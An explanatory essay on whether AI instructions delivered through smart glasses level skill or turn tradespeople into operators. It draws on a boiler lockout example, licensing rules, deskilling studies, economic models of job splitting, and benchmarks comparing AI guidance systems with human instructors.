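# AI Instructions and the Skilled Trades: Does AI Level Skill or Remove It?

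## What does it mean to level or remove skill in a trade?

The skilled trades are occupations in which people build, install, maintain and repair physical things, such as plumbing, welding, electrical work, heating engineering and vehicle repair. People learn them mostly by working beside someone who already knows the trade. A newcomer usually needs years of training before working alone, and an AI system that can see the job might shorten that. Smart glasses, which have a camera, a microphone and a speaker or display, can send what the wearer sees to software. The software returns the next instruction as speech or as augmented reality (AR), meaning text, arrows or shapes that appear over the wearer's view of the workplace. AI-directed labour is an arrangement in which an AI system decides the steps and people do the physical work.

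Some people expect AI instructions to turn tradespeople into operators who carry them out. Others expect the instructions to extend what trained people can do. The two groups often misunderstand each other because "skill" can mean what a worker gets done with the tool, what the job demands, or what the worker can still do without the tool.

### A boiler that keeps shutting down

A household calls a heating engineer because its gas boiler keeps shutting down a while after each reset. Heating engineers call this kind of shutdown a lockout. The controls have detected a fault and keep the burner off until someone presses the reset button. Baxi, a boiler maker, allows five resets within an hour on one model and says a registered engineer should investigate any repeated fault.

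The engineer's work relies partly on recalling facts. Ideal Boilers' *Installation and Servicing Logic Heat H* (2018), the manual for one range of household boilers, lists L1 as the display code for overheating or a lack of water flow and L2 as the code for a failure to ignite, and it specifies a gas pressure of more than 18 millibars at the boiler. Another maker, Vaillant, uses F.22 for water pressure below 0.5 bar, according to its *ecoTEC plus Installation and maintenance instructions*. Few engineers can remember every maker's codes, and none has to, since they can find the manual by searching on a phone.

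Diagnosis means getting from the fault code to the cause. Ideal Boilers supply charts of yes-or-no questions for this. The chart for L2 starts with whether the boiler lights briefly and then goes out, and its branches lead to the gas pressure, the electrode that senses the flame, a blocked condensate pipe, the flue, the spark generator and the voltage at the gas valve. So a good part of diagnosis was already written as instructions before smart glasses. The engineer still has to answer the questions correctly. An intermittent fault may not appear during the visit. Gas pressure may be fine with the cooker off and too low with it on, and Vaillant has the engineer check it with every other gas appliance in the house running.

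Replacing a faulty ignition electrode takes hand skill. Someone has to remove the burner, disconnect two leads, undo two screws, fit a new gasket and make sure the spark gap is 3.5 millimetres. The trade also requires judgement about safety. An engineer who finds carbon monoxide in the boiler's air supply has to look for the leak in the flue, and Vaillant's instructions require the boiler to stay off if the engineer cannot fix it. Applying that rule can mean deciding whether a borderline reading is real, and then telling a family in January that they will have no heating that night.

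In Great Britain, people and businesses are responsible for the result of gas work, whoever or whatever supplied the advice. *The Gas Safety (Installation and Use) Regulations 1998* require anyone who works on a gas fitting to be competent to do so, and employers must make sure of it. With small exceptions, the business must also belong to a class that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, has approved.

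*Gas engineering operative*, Skills England's official description of the occupation, has separate entries for nearly all of this. It lists fault-finding and combustion theory under knowledge, rectifying faults and acting on unsafe situations under skills, and taking responsibility for the work under behaviours. It also counts finding, reading and following technical documents as a skill. Following instructions is therefore already part of the trade, and a heating engineer does not become an operator by working from a manual.

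### How people enter a trade

People usually enter a trade through an apprenticeship, which combines paid, supervised work with some classes. They then take an examination and often get a licence. Occupational licensing rules let only qualified people do or certify certain work.

Texas requires journeyman electricians to complete 8,000 hours of on-the-job training under a master electrician, or about four years of full-time work, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Apply for a New Journeyman Electrician License*. Apprentices may take the exam after 7,000 hours. The licence must be renewed every year, and its holder still works under a master's general supervision.

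Proof of competence carries more weight in British gas work. The Institution of Gas Engineers and Managers (IGEM) cites HSE's code of practice, under which new entrants complete an industry-recognised training course and then pass an assessment. One route is an apprenticeship, which typically lasted 18 months, plus three for the assessment, under a version that Skills England replaced in December 2025. Energy & Environment Awards' *Gas Engineering Operative Level 3 v1.2* divides that assessment into a practical test with questions, an interview about a portfolio of work and a multiple-choice paper. Engineers then register by type of appliance. HSE explains that the back of an engineer's identity card shows the categories in which the holder has qualified, such as cookers, boilers or gas fires. Newcomers with no track record serve a probation and report every gas job so that an inspector can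 look at it.

A licensing board cannot see skill directly, so it requires the hours of work in which skill normally forms, plus an exam for the part that an exam can test. The hours requirement assumes that 8,000 hours beside a master electrician teach an apprentice roughly what they always have. AI guidance could make that assumption wrong. With good instructions, a person might do sound work after far fewer hours, or might complete all 8,000 without learning what apprentices usually learn.

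### Skill in the job and skill in the person

A tool levels skill when it narrows the performance gap between less and more skilled workers who both use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experienced engineers fix 90 out of 100 lockouts on the first visit and trainees fix 40. If the engineers fix 92 and the trainees 75 once everyone wears the glasses, the gap has shrunk from 50 to 17, and the glasses have levelled skill. If the engineers fix 98 and the trainees 48, both groups have improved but the gap is still 50, so the glasses have not levelled skill.

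Deskilling is a change to a job that lowers the skill needed to do it, regardless of how skilled the worker is. A heating firm would deskill the boiler call if it sent someone to photograph the display and swap whichever part the software specified, leaving every decision to the software or to an engineer in an office. Even someone with thirty years in the trade would be an operator in that job, meaning a worker who carries out steps decided elsewhere and isn't expected to diagnose, plan or adapt.

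Labour statisticians draw a similar line. The International Labour Organization's classification of occupations, ISCO-08, which WHO reproduces, has one group for craft and related trades workers, who apply specific knowledge and skills to build, fit and repair things, and another for machine operators and assemblers. As worded in Open Risk Manual's *ISCO Major Group 8 Plant And Machine Operators And Assemblers*, assemblers put products together "according to strict specifications and procedures", and the work requires an ability to cope with a pace set by machines. Yet the classification puts most occupations in both groups at the same skill level, the second on its scale, and separates them by kind of work. A tradesperson who moved from one group to the other would not count as less skilled on that scale. The operators' group also includes train and lorry drivers, who make many decisions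 themselves, so it is wider than "operator" in the sense of someone who only carries out steps.

Skill decay is a person's loss, through lack of use, of a skill they once had. An engineer who could once trace a lockout unaided, but has relied on the glasses for three winters, may no longer be able to do it fluently without them. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the part of the work that would have taught it. An apprentice whose glasses named the fault on every call has never learned to find faults unaided.

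Medical writers use "deskilling" for what happens to the person. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, defines it as the atrophy of a skill that the learner previously had. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, follows Ke and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* and uses a similar definition, with never-skilling as the parallel risk for students. Both papers describe skill decay, so a medical finding of "deskilling" is not a claim about jobs. Quinn also relays the term mis-skilling, which means learning something false from a tool's errors, as when an apprentice comes to believe that L2 always means a bad electrode.

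Never-skilling can affect experienced workers as well as the young. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that expertise is uneven within one person's practice, and a clinician with long general experience can still meet a case that matches no pattern they know. The same must be true of an engineer who has worked on gas boilers for twenty years and then meets an unfamiliar system. The engineer is also a learner on that job and can fail to acquire the skill.

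Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. For example, Ideal Boilers warn the engineer not to overtighten the screw on the fan's mounting bracket, but fitters learn how tight is too tight by feel, often by stripping a thread or two. How far written or spoken instructions can help depends heavily on how much of a trade relies on such knowledge.

### Three claims that can come apart

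The general worry about AI and the trades contains three claims: that guided beginners perform closer to experts, that employers redesign the job so that it needs less training, and that workers end up knowing less. Any of these can be true while the others are false. People tend to describe each as leading to the next, which may sometimes happen.

AI help may improve performance without any loss of knowledge. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate people after they have had AI help, reports that Karny and colleagues found immediate benefits from assistance in a 2024 experiment, but detected neither a decline in skill afterwards nor any learning that carried over. Better performance would not by itself change the job. If trainees with glasses matched registered engineers on every lockout tomorrow, the law on who may do gas work would stay the same.

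A job can also come to need less training without AI and without anyone forgetting anything. Utah licenses residential electricians separately from full journeymen. One route in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Apply for a Residential Journeyman Electrician License* takes 4,000 supervised hours, a two-year course with 288 classroom hours, and written and practical exams. For the full journeyman license, SLCC (2021), a community college in Salt Lake City, lists four years, 8,000 hours on the job and 576 in class, exactly twice as much. The state set this division, not employers, but a firm that staffs its house-wiring crews with residential licensees has filled part of an electrician's work with people who needed half the training and are no worse at wiring houses for it.

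Loss of knowledge without a redesigned job is the hardest of the three to document. The best-known possible example comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues. After AI assistance became routine, experienced doctors working without it found adenomas in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. These doctors had finished training long before, so a cut in training can't explain the drop. It is uncertain whether lost skill does, because the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, only nineteen doctors took part, and two related measures did not fall significantly. An earlier randomised trial had also found no benefit from the same class of AI, so if both results hold, doctors lost skill by using a kind of tool that had not improved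 their work.

### What each claim needs as evidence

Skill levelling is measured by performance with the aid, and measuring it requires results for both beginners and experts, with and without the tool. Studies that leave out one of these four groups can mislead. Comparing the guided trainee's 75 with the unaided engineer's 90, for example, ignores how the glasses might help the engineer. The gap can also close without beginners improving, if prompts slow the experts down or the test is too easy. If everyone is given a boiler whose only fault is a closed valve, beginners and experts will score the same, and the test won't measure their skill.

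Changes in hiring and training can show whether employers have redesigned a job, which performance figures cannot settle. The evidence includes the qualifications in job advertisements, the length of apprenticeships, whom a firm sends to a lockout and what it lets that person decide. This evidence can still mislead, because a firm may hire less trained people when it is short of engineers, whether or not it uses the glasses. A firm may also keep asking for a full qualification, out of habit or because the law requires it, after the work no longer needs one.

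To find out whether workers know less, somebody has to take away the aid and test what they can do without it. Scores with the aid are no substitute. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had participants solve logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was removed, and predictions from their aided scores overestimated how they would do alone. The experimenters varied the cost of asking, but participants chose whether to ask, so some of the difference may come from who asked rather than from the help itself.

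Randomised trials address that objection. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran a series of them with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved performance in the short term, but afterwards people did significantly worse without it and were more likely to give up. The form of the help also matters. In a high-school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also cites, unrestricted AI raised practice scores but lowered later unaided ones, while a tutor that guided students in stages largely avoided the harm. These studies all tested desk work over fairly short periods, so it would be rash to assume the effect would be the same size in a trade.

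For the boiler job, a proper test would have an instructor plant a fault in a training boiler and take the glasses away. To measure skill decay, the instructor would compare an engineer's score with their own score from before the glasses arrived, ideally alongside the scores of colleagues who never wore them, since people and boilers change over the years anyway. To measure never-skilling, the instructor would have to compare apprentices who learned with the glasses to apprentices who spent the same months learning without them, because there is no earlier score. The instructor would also have to score the parts of the job separately, because an apprentice might fit an electrode perfectly without knowing why the boiler needed one.

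## Why might AI instructions turn a tradesperson into an operator?

The case for expecting AI to turn tradespeople into operators has four premises:

1. Much of a tradesperson's expertise is information.
2. An AI system can supply that information at the moment the worker needs it.
3. A beginner can carry out the steps once the system has chosen them.
4. Employers save money by giving the work to cheaper people.

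If all four are true, a firm can send a beginner with smart glasses to a job that used to need a trained engineer, and its competitors will have to match its prices.

The boiler lockout partly fits this argument. Much of what the engineer needs to know is already in the maker's manual, and a system that can read the boiler's display could give the relevant instructions one step at a time. But the beginner still has to fit the new gasket without tearing it, and one wrong answer in the fault chart will lead them down the wrong branch. So the argument also requires that beginners can manage the physical steps, and that the system can detect when they haven't.

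Studies of which jobs AI might affect can easily miss this possibility. In the interview *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss* (Rodriguez, Moore and colleagues, 2023), the economist Michael Webb said that exposure to AI rises with pay and peaks around the 88th percentile of salaries, among people such as lawyers and accountants. Robots threaten mostly low-paid work. An operator's job falls between these two cases because AI makes the decisions while the person still does the physical work.

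### AI-directed labour

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider how fast physical production could grow once AI can do most human thinking. They expect AI-directed labour to come first, then factories where robots build more robots, and eventually manufacturing by very small machines.

In the AI-directed labour stage, workers wear sensors, which could be as simple as phones with cameras and microphones. AI systems watch the work and give each person specific advice in real time. They also use the recordings to improve how whole factories run, and coordinate large projects by tracking what everyone is doing. Davidson and Hadshar put this stage first because it requires better AI but not better robots. They think it could spread quickly in principle, though regulation and people's ability to adapt would affect the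 pace.

They estimate that physical output might rise about tenfold. More productive workers contribute a factor of about 2, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better-run organisations contribute about 3, since top firms are roughly three times as productive as the average. People moving into manual work after AI has made their thinking redundant contribute another factor of 2. The product is 12, which they round to about 10. They call the paper a "rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

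The three factors depend on different things. To double the output of individual workers, AI would have to lift the average person to about three standard deviations above the mean, a level that roughly one worker in 740 reaches if output follows a bell curve. Knowledge accounts for some of that gap, but so must strength, stamina and care, which advice in an earpiece can't supply. The largest factor, 3 for better-run firms, doesn't require anyone to become an operator, since an electrician who never waits for materials gets more done with the same skill. The factor for extra manual workers depends most on the operator argument, because former office workers would have to do useful physical work without years of training.

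Davidson and Hadshar think wages for physical work might rise at this stage, though they are less sure if many more people start doing it. They also suggest that wages might become more equal, because people whose movements AI directs are easier to substitute for one another. They don't claim that any of this would be good, and they warn that people might lose some of their freedom in exchange for the extra output.

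They don't expect it to last, either. People can only work so efficiently, so further demand would go into developing robots, which would gradually take over the physical work until they did all of it better than people. On this view, the operator's job would be temporary, and an apprentice who starts today might see the trade change twice, first when AI instructions turn tradespeople into operators and again when robots replace the operators.

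### Splitting a job to save wages

An employer can gain from guided beginners long before AI matches an expert, because dividing a job into parts lets the employer pay for only the skill each part needs. The English mathematician Charles Babbage made this point about manufacturers nearly two centuries ago in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures*. A person who does the whole job must be skilled enough for its hardest part, and the employer pays for that skill even during the easiest part.

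Babbage's example was a pin factory, where a boy earned four and a half pence a day and the best-paid man earned 72. Dividing the work among them, the factory made a pound of pins for about 13 pence. It would have cost about 46 if the best-paid man had done every step, even at the same speed. Babbage also reasoned that someone who learned one process could earn a living much sooner than someone who spent the usual five or seven years learning a whole trade, so more families would have their children learn it and wages would soon fall. The writer Harry Braverman later built a theory of deskilling on Babbage's principle.

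Suppose a repair takes ten hours, of which two need a skilled person. If someone who earns 40 an hour does all of it, the labour costs 400. If that person does only the two skilled hours and someone who earns 18 an hour does the other eight, the labour costs 80 plus 144, or 224. The employer saves 44% by dividing the work differently, even though no one's skill has improved.

Splitting the job has costs too. The skilled worker has to travel, find out what has been done and check it, while the cheaper worker may be waiting. One extra hour for each of them adds 58. If one more job in ten also had to be redone from scratch, at 400 a time, that would add an average of 40 per job. These additions bring the total to 322, which is still less than 400, but they remove more than half of the saving.

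Short jobs are even harder to split. For a one-hour visit with half an hour of skilled work, splitting the work cuts the labour cost from 40 to 29, but the skilled worker's extra half-hour drive adds 20, bringing the total to 49. A heating firm therefore has good reason to send one engineer who can do everything.

Small firms have a further problem. Babbage pointed out that once the best division of work is known, a factory will have higher costs unless its staff is a multiple of the team that division requires. The ten-hour repair needs one skilled worker for every four lower-paid ones. A firm with one electrician and two assistants would need the electrician's skill for only half the day. For the other half, it would pay 40 an hour for work that someone on 18 could do.

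AI instructions could remove much of this cost. Guidance through glasses involves no driving, and a two-person firm could use just ten minutes of it. It also suits repairs where nobody can predict when the expert will be needed. If software replaced the skilled worker entirely, the ten hours would cost 180 plus the price of the software. Before counting that price, this is only 44 less than the 224 for a job split between two people, whereas splitting the job saved 176. In this example, then, a firm can get most of the saving by keeping its expert, moving that person to an office and using AI to help lower-paid workers with the rest.

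### When asking is cheaper than learning

Babbage took the skill each task needs as fixed, but a firm can choose how much its workers learn and how often they ask for help. Garicano modelled this choice in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). In his model, production workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the unusual ones to specialists, so the firm does not have to teach everybody everything. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) quotes an earlier statement of the idea by the economist Harold Demsetz: "Direction substitutes for education".

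A simplified version of the model needs only one equation. Rank the problems in a trade from the most common to the rarest, and let z be how far down the list a worker has learned. F(z) is the share of problems that the worker can then solve alone. Each unit of learning costs c and each question costs h, so the firm chooses the z that minimises

cz + h(1 − F(z))

Suppose that F(z) = 1 − e^(−z), so each further unit of learning covers rarer problems and helps less. At the margin, learning costs c and saves h·e^(−z) in questions. The firm trains its workers until the two are equal, at which point they solve a share 1 − c/h of problems alone. If asking costs no more than learning (h ≤ c), the firm teaches them nothing.

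| Cost of learning (c) | Cost of asking (h) | Amount learned (z) | Share solved alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0% |

When the cost of asking a question falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the cost of learning stays the same, workers solve 50% of problems alone, down from 90%. They ask five times as often at a fifth of the price, so the firm spends the same amount on questions, but it cuts training by 70%. If a question costs only 0.05, the firm has no reason to teach workers anything, and they become operators. If the costs of asking and learning both fall to a fifth of their original levels, workers learn as much as before.

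The model's result therefore depends on whether AI makes asking for help easier by more than it makes learning easier. Glasses that show an apprentice which screw to turn make asking easier. The same glasses could also make learning easier by showing what the screw does and why the boiler failed. AI will probably make a bigger difference to asking, because an answer from software costs very little compared with an expert's time, while an apprentice still needs practice to learn. This is a guess, and it could be wrong if AI turns out to be a very good teacher.

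*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) adds AI mistakes to the same kind of model. People have to check the AI's answers and pass doubtful cases to someone else, which raises the cost of asking it a question. In the simplified version, if checking raised that cost from 0.1 to 0.25, the firm would want workers who could solve 80% of problems alone instead of 50%. The equation leaves out that a worker who has learned very little will be bad at checking.

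Easier communication also raises experts' pay, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg explain, because each expert can help more people. Workers with less knowledge become more alike, because what they know matters less when help is easy to get. This resembles the flatter wages that Davidson and Hadshar describe, except that the gap in pay between a few people at the top and everybody else grows.

Firms adopted both kinds of technology well before AI, so researchers could test the theory. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013; final version 2014) distinguishes technology that gives people information from technology that helps them communicate. It illustrates the difference with nurses and ambassadors. Better information lets a nurse diagnose complaints that once needed a doctor. Ambassadors used to make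 decisions about war and peace because home was too far away to consult, and they lost that power when communication became easy.

The data came from about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Interviewers asked plant managers who set the pace of work and who allocated tasks, and the researchers counted workers as autonomous if they mostly decided both. They then compared plants with and without two technologies: computer-aided design and manufacturing software, which gives production workers information, and an intranet (a firm's internal network), which makes communication easier.

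Workers had more autonomy in firms that used the design and manufacturing software, as the theory implies. They had less in firms with intranets, but in the main results that difference could have been due to chance. Plant managers had significantly less autonomy from head office where there was an intranet. The effects on workers were small. The researchers calculated that a 60% increase in the use of the software would be associated with a 1.6% rise in worker autonomy, and a 60% increase in intranets with a 0.8% fall.

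This evidence moderately supports the idea that the two kinds of technology have opposite effects, but only weakly supports the claim that easier communication takes decisions away from people on the shop floor. Bloom and colleagues could check cause and effect for plant managers, partly using differences between countries in the price of data lines. They had no such check for the workers' software, so firms that already trusted their workers may have bought more of it. Control over the pace of work is also different from diagnosing a fault. Smart glasses belong to both categories, since a firm might buy them to give its engineers every maker's manual and later use them to issue orders.

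### Autor's case for extending expertise

The economist David Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, agrees that AI can guide people through difficult work as they do it, but disagrees about who could use the guidance. He thinks AI could let people with foundational training take on work now done by more elite experts, but will not generally let untrained people do high-stakes tasks. He presents this as something a society could achieve if it used AI well, not as a forecast.

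Autor's main reason is that tools are usually more useful to people with training. A nail gun saves a roofer a lot of time but is a serious hazard to a hobbyist. Autor also imagines replacing the fuse box in his nineteenth-century house by following a YouTube video, having never touched a pair of electrical pliers. Partway through, he discovers that his fuse box differs from the one in the video, and he now risks a shock or a fire whether he turns back or carries on. An electrician could have made good use of the same video, knowing how to handle high-voltage circuits and what to do when a job doesn't match the instructions. Similarly, Autor thinks an experienced medical worker could use AI guidance to master a new type of catheter, while an untrained person would be in trouble as soon as something unexpected happened.

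The best reply is that an AI system with a camera can respond to the fuse box in front of it. Autor's amateur gets into difficulty because he is following a video, and his box differs from the one it shows. Garicano gave Mounk a modest example of AI's advantage in *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. When the family dishwasher broke, they sent ChatGPT a photograph, it identified a stuck part, and they removed the part without calling anyone out. Autor himself writes that AI is very good at acquiring tacit knowledge and can exercise expert judgement. If he is right, AI should be able to help when a job doesn't go as expected, which is when he says workers need their own training.

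But a wrong guess about the dishwasher would probably have cost the family only some time. In a live fuse box, a beginner can touch the wrong conductor before getting any warning. A camera also can't check by touch whether a terminal is tight. Autor's argument is therefore stronger where mistakes are fast and dangerous than where people can see and undo them. Garicano doesn't conclude from his dishwasher that repairers are no longer needed. He told Mounk that most jobs involve much more than the tasks a machine does easily, including tacit knowledge such as a contractor's sense of which electrician is reliable.

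Whether AI instructions turn a tradesperson into an operator depends largely on how much foundational training the worker needs, and Autor gives no figure. If an electrician needs the full four years before AI guidance is safe to use, apprenticeships can stay roughly as they are. If six months of electrical safety training is enough, employers lose most of their reason to pay for the rest, and Autor's well-supported worker becomes hard to tell from an operator.

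His main precedent is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an additional master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe medicines. Their number in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary reached $125,900. Electronic patient records helped them make decisions that doctors used to make. Nurse practitioners also needed new training programmes, a certification system and a long political fight with the American Medical Association.

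That example is less comforting for an electrician than for a nurse. Autor lists electricians alongside doctors and architects as experts who combine set procedures with judgement. The electrician is therefore in the doctor's position, and the person who gains is a less trained worker who can now do some of the electrician's work. An electrician's assistant might welcome this, but the electrician could reasonably see it as another case of an employer buying only as much skill as each task needs.

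Autor also gives a reason to doubt that operators' jobs would be secure. He quotes the management theorist Frederick Taylor, who wrote in 1911 that most workmen received "complete written instructions" for the next day's tasks. Such rule-following work later proved easy for computers to take over. Autor does not expect robots to take over physical work in unpredictable places soon, and in 2024 he cited the failure of self-driving cars to arrive. That evidence is weaker now. Mounk describes Waymo's driverless cars as much safer than human drivers, though regulation still holds them back. A robot that can drive through a city can't necessarily fit a burner in a cramped cupboard, but it is no longer safe to assume that unpredictable surroundings will protect a job for decades.

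Autor concedes that tools can destroy expertise. London cab drivers train for years to memorise the city's streets, but navigation apps have made that knowledge economically unnecessary by giving millions of other drivers the same directions. He contrasts cab drivers with air traffic controllers, whose expertise would be of little use without radar and radios. Radar gave controllers information they couldn't have had before and left the decisions to them.

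AI instructions could affect a heating engineer in either way. A system that only looks up fault codes replaces a manual, but one that reliably finds the faulty part replaces diagnosis, which is much of what a customer pays for. The engineer's position would then depend on how many other people could safely do the remaining work. Fitting a gas burner is harder than driving a car, and far fewer people can already do it. Autor has since examined this question of scarcity and pay with Neil Thompson.

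## Can AI systems see a job and give correct instructions for it?

Anyone who expects AI to turn tradespeople into operators must assume that an AI system can follow a physical job closely enough to give the right instruction at the right moment. As of late 2026, AI systems can write out the steps of many jobs, but they are much worse at watching someone work and noticing, unprompted, that the person needs help. A beginner depends on unprompted help far more than an electrician does, because beginners often don't know they have made a mistake.

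### From the camera to the next instruction

Suppose a beginner wearing smart glasses has to replace the ignition electrode in a boiler that keeps locking out. The guidance system must see the job, identify the parts, work out which step the beginner has reached, find the relevant instructions, choose one, deliver it and check the result. An error at any stage carries through to the later ones.

The camera points wherever the wearer's head points, so when a fitter reaches behind a burner and works by feel, the camera records the front of the casing. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, describes simulated emergencies in which ambulance crews wore camera glasses while doctors advised them remotely. Across the fifteen teams analysed, shared visual attention averaged 55.6%, and the doctors missed some views, which software receiving the same video would also miss.

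Speech input can fail as well. In *Human-centric Maintenance Process Through Integration of AI, Speech, and AR*, Khanna, Kour and Karim (2025) tested a voice-logging tool on Microsoft's HoloLens 2 headset, with one team member inspecting a length of railway track in cold weather. The tool transcribed speech reliably, but they left noisy places to later work, so the test doesn't show whether it would work in a boiler room or on a building site.

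Next, the software has to recognise parts and tools. Current systems mostly use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text together. Such a model should be able to read L2 off a display easily. Telling apart two boilers from the same range that take different gaskets is harder, as is spotting a hairline crack in an electrode from arm's length. Khanna and colleagues propose avoiding part of the problem by fixing a QR code to each machine, so that a scan brings up its type and service history. A railway can do that with equipment it owns, but a heating engineer may have to work on a boiler that somebody else fitted twelve years ago.

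The system then has to work out which step the worker has reached. *ProcAgent* (2026) describes software that represents the job as a set of states with permitted moves between them. If the video shows a step done in a permitted order, the software records it silently. If the video conflicts with the permitted order, the user makes the final decision. That suits an engineer, who can explain that the old gasket came off with the burner, but a beginner may not know where the gasket went.

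Elapsed time is a poor substitute for seeing the work. *Speak When You See It* (Chen, 2026) describes a test recording in which two steps had each been under way for 20.5 seconds. One had just ended and the other had 87 seconds to go, but an AI model without special training ranked them the wrong way round.

Retrieval means fetching the instructions for a step from a manual or from records of past repairs. One danger is that the system fetches the right page from the wrong manual. The 3.5 millimetre spark gap applies to one range of boilers, and a beginner who heard another maker's figure would have no reason to doubt it. Khanna and colleagues point out that maintenance workers usually write up repair records at the end of a shift, which can introduce errors about what failed and in what order things happened.

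Even when a system has the procedure, the right response is sometimes a warning rather than the next step. *GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a cook making a pizza in a mug who is about to measure out salt. The system should first remind the cook to use a clean, dry spoon. None of the six AI models compared in the paper gave this reminder. Four moved on to another ingredient and two stayed silent. Choosing the next instruction is harder in fault-finding than in a recipe, because each test result changes which test should come next.

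The instruction reaches the worker as speech or on a display. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FLUID*, built a voice agent that typically began answering about 1.2 seconds after a question, which is quick enough for most repairs. It also talked during 15 to 21% of the time the user was speaking. Text doesn't interrupt anyone, but it can cover the part the worker needs to see. Prototypes such as *Pro²Assist* (2026) pair AR glasses with a separate server, so a worker in a cellar with no phone signal could lose guidance halfway through the job.

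Finally, the system has to detect mistakes. *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (2026) distinguishes between leaving out a step, adding one, doing one differently and failing to achieve a step's goal. It separates all of these from an action that repairs an earlier failure. A missing step is hard to detect because it never appears on the video. *RegulAR* (2026), which describes an AR assistant that tracks how steps depend on one another, reports that software can't judge most errors from a single movement. For example, putting the burner back is correct only if the new gasket is in place.

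Someone may also have to predict the mistakes. In tests for *IndEgo* (2025), a collection of first-person videos of industrial work, researchers gave models the expected action and a common error, then asked questions such as whether a trolley's hatch was still open at the end. This method works for errors that someone has predicted. Even a correct detection is useful only if it comes in time. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), another survey of smart glasses, also recommends that the system hand over to a human expert when it is very uncertain.

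### Tests against human instructors

Zhao and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between AI systems and people. They used two sets of recordings in which a remote instructor watched through a user's head-worn camera and talked them through a task. Users in the WTaG recordings had the recipe in advance and could often carry on alone, while those in HoloAssist relied on the instructor for most steps. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey, reports that HoloAssist covers 20 kinds of manual task and calls current models brittle at detecting mistakes as they happen.

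For each remark that an instructor needed to make unprompted, the researchers marked three times: the first sign that help might be needed (t_early), the point at which there was enough evidence (t_evid) and the point at which the remark stopped being useful (t_latest). An AI system that makes an equivalent remark at time t scores:

- 1 − 0.7 × ((t_evid − t) / (t_evid − t_early))² if t falls between t_early and t_evid
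- √cos((π/2) × (t − t_evid) / (t_latest − t_evid)) if t falls between t_evid and t_latest
- 0 at any other time, or if it never makes the remark

Suppose the beginner reaches for the burner without the new gasket at 10 seconds, has clearly forgotten it by 14 seconds, and has closed everything up by 24 seconds. A warning at 14 seconds scores 1, one at 19 seconds scores 0.84, and one at 24 seconds scores 0. The system's score is the average over all the necessary remarks.

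| Unprompted help, average score | WTaG | HoloAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Human instructors | 0.921 | 0.881 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| The researchers' own agent | 0.046 | 0.062 |

Google released Gemini 3.8 Live, its model for real-time conversation, in September 2026, so these scores reflect recent technology. Three other systems scored 0.046 or lower. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers drew the time windows around remarks that these same instructors had made. A different good instructor would probably score lower, and a sensible AI remark that no instructor made would score nothing. This is unlikely to explain a fourteenfold gap, especially as every system received the task's instructions and an accurate record of the conversation so far.

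Much of the difficulty is knowing when to speak. Telling Gemini when to respond in the WTaG sessions raised its score for unprompted help from 0.063 to 0.259. Also telling it what kind of event had occurred and what had just happened raised the score to 0.354. So even with this information, the model often gave the wrong help. Speaking more often is not a good solution either. A version of the researchers' agent that decided directly whether to speak scored 0.119 and 0.171 on the two sets, but it made about 15 to 17 unprompted remarks a minute, and more than 60% of them were repeats.

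The right amount of help also depends on the person. After a user finished a step, the instructor needed to say something 12.9% of the time in WTaG and 65.9% of the time in HoloAssist. A system that announces the next step whenever the last one ends would suit a complete beginner but frustrate a heating engineer. To serve both, it would have to judge what each already knows.

Earlier tests found a similar weakness. *GuideMe* contains 224 hours of video, more than a third of it technical fieldwork and computer support. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, an older Google model, 33.0 out of 100 for its instructions, 20.2 for pointing out errors and 23.1 for correcting them. By default, the model worked from an accurate history of the guidance so far. On a subset of videos, it had to rely on its own earlier remarks instead, which is closer to a real repair, and it wrongly stayed silent at 36.4%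 of test moments, up from 23.1%.

Errors build up over a long job. *Streaming Interventions* (Bhattacharyya, 2026) introduced Ego-MC-Bench, a test in which AI models watch people cook in real kitchens and must correct mistakes as they occur. The test uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model catches most mistakes and raises few false alarms. Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.18 on single steps and 0.08 on whole recipes.

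These scores can overstate what the models see, so a moderate score for catching mistakes doesn't prove that a model has understood the work. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the video, raises an alarm 25 seconds into every step and declares the step complete at 30 seconds. It scored 0.373 on Ego-MC-Bench, where the best published result was 0.27. The rule would still be useless as an instructor, since it confirmed no correct step in time.

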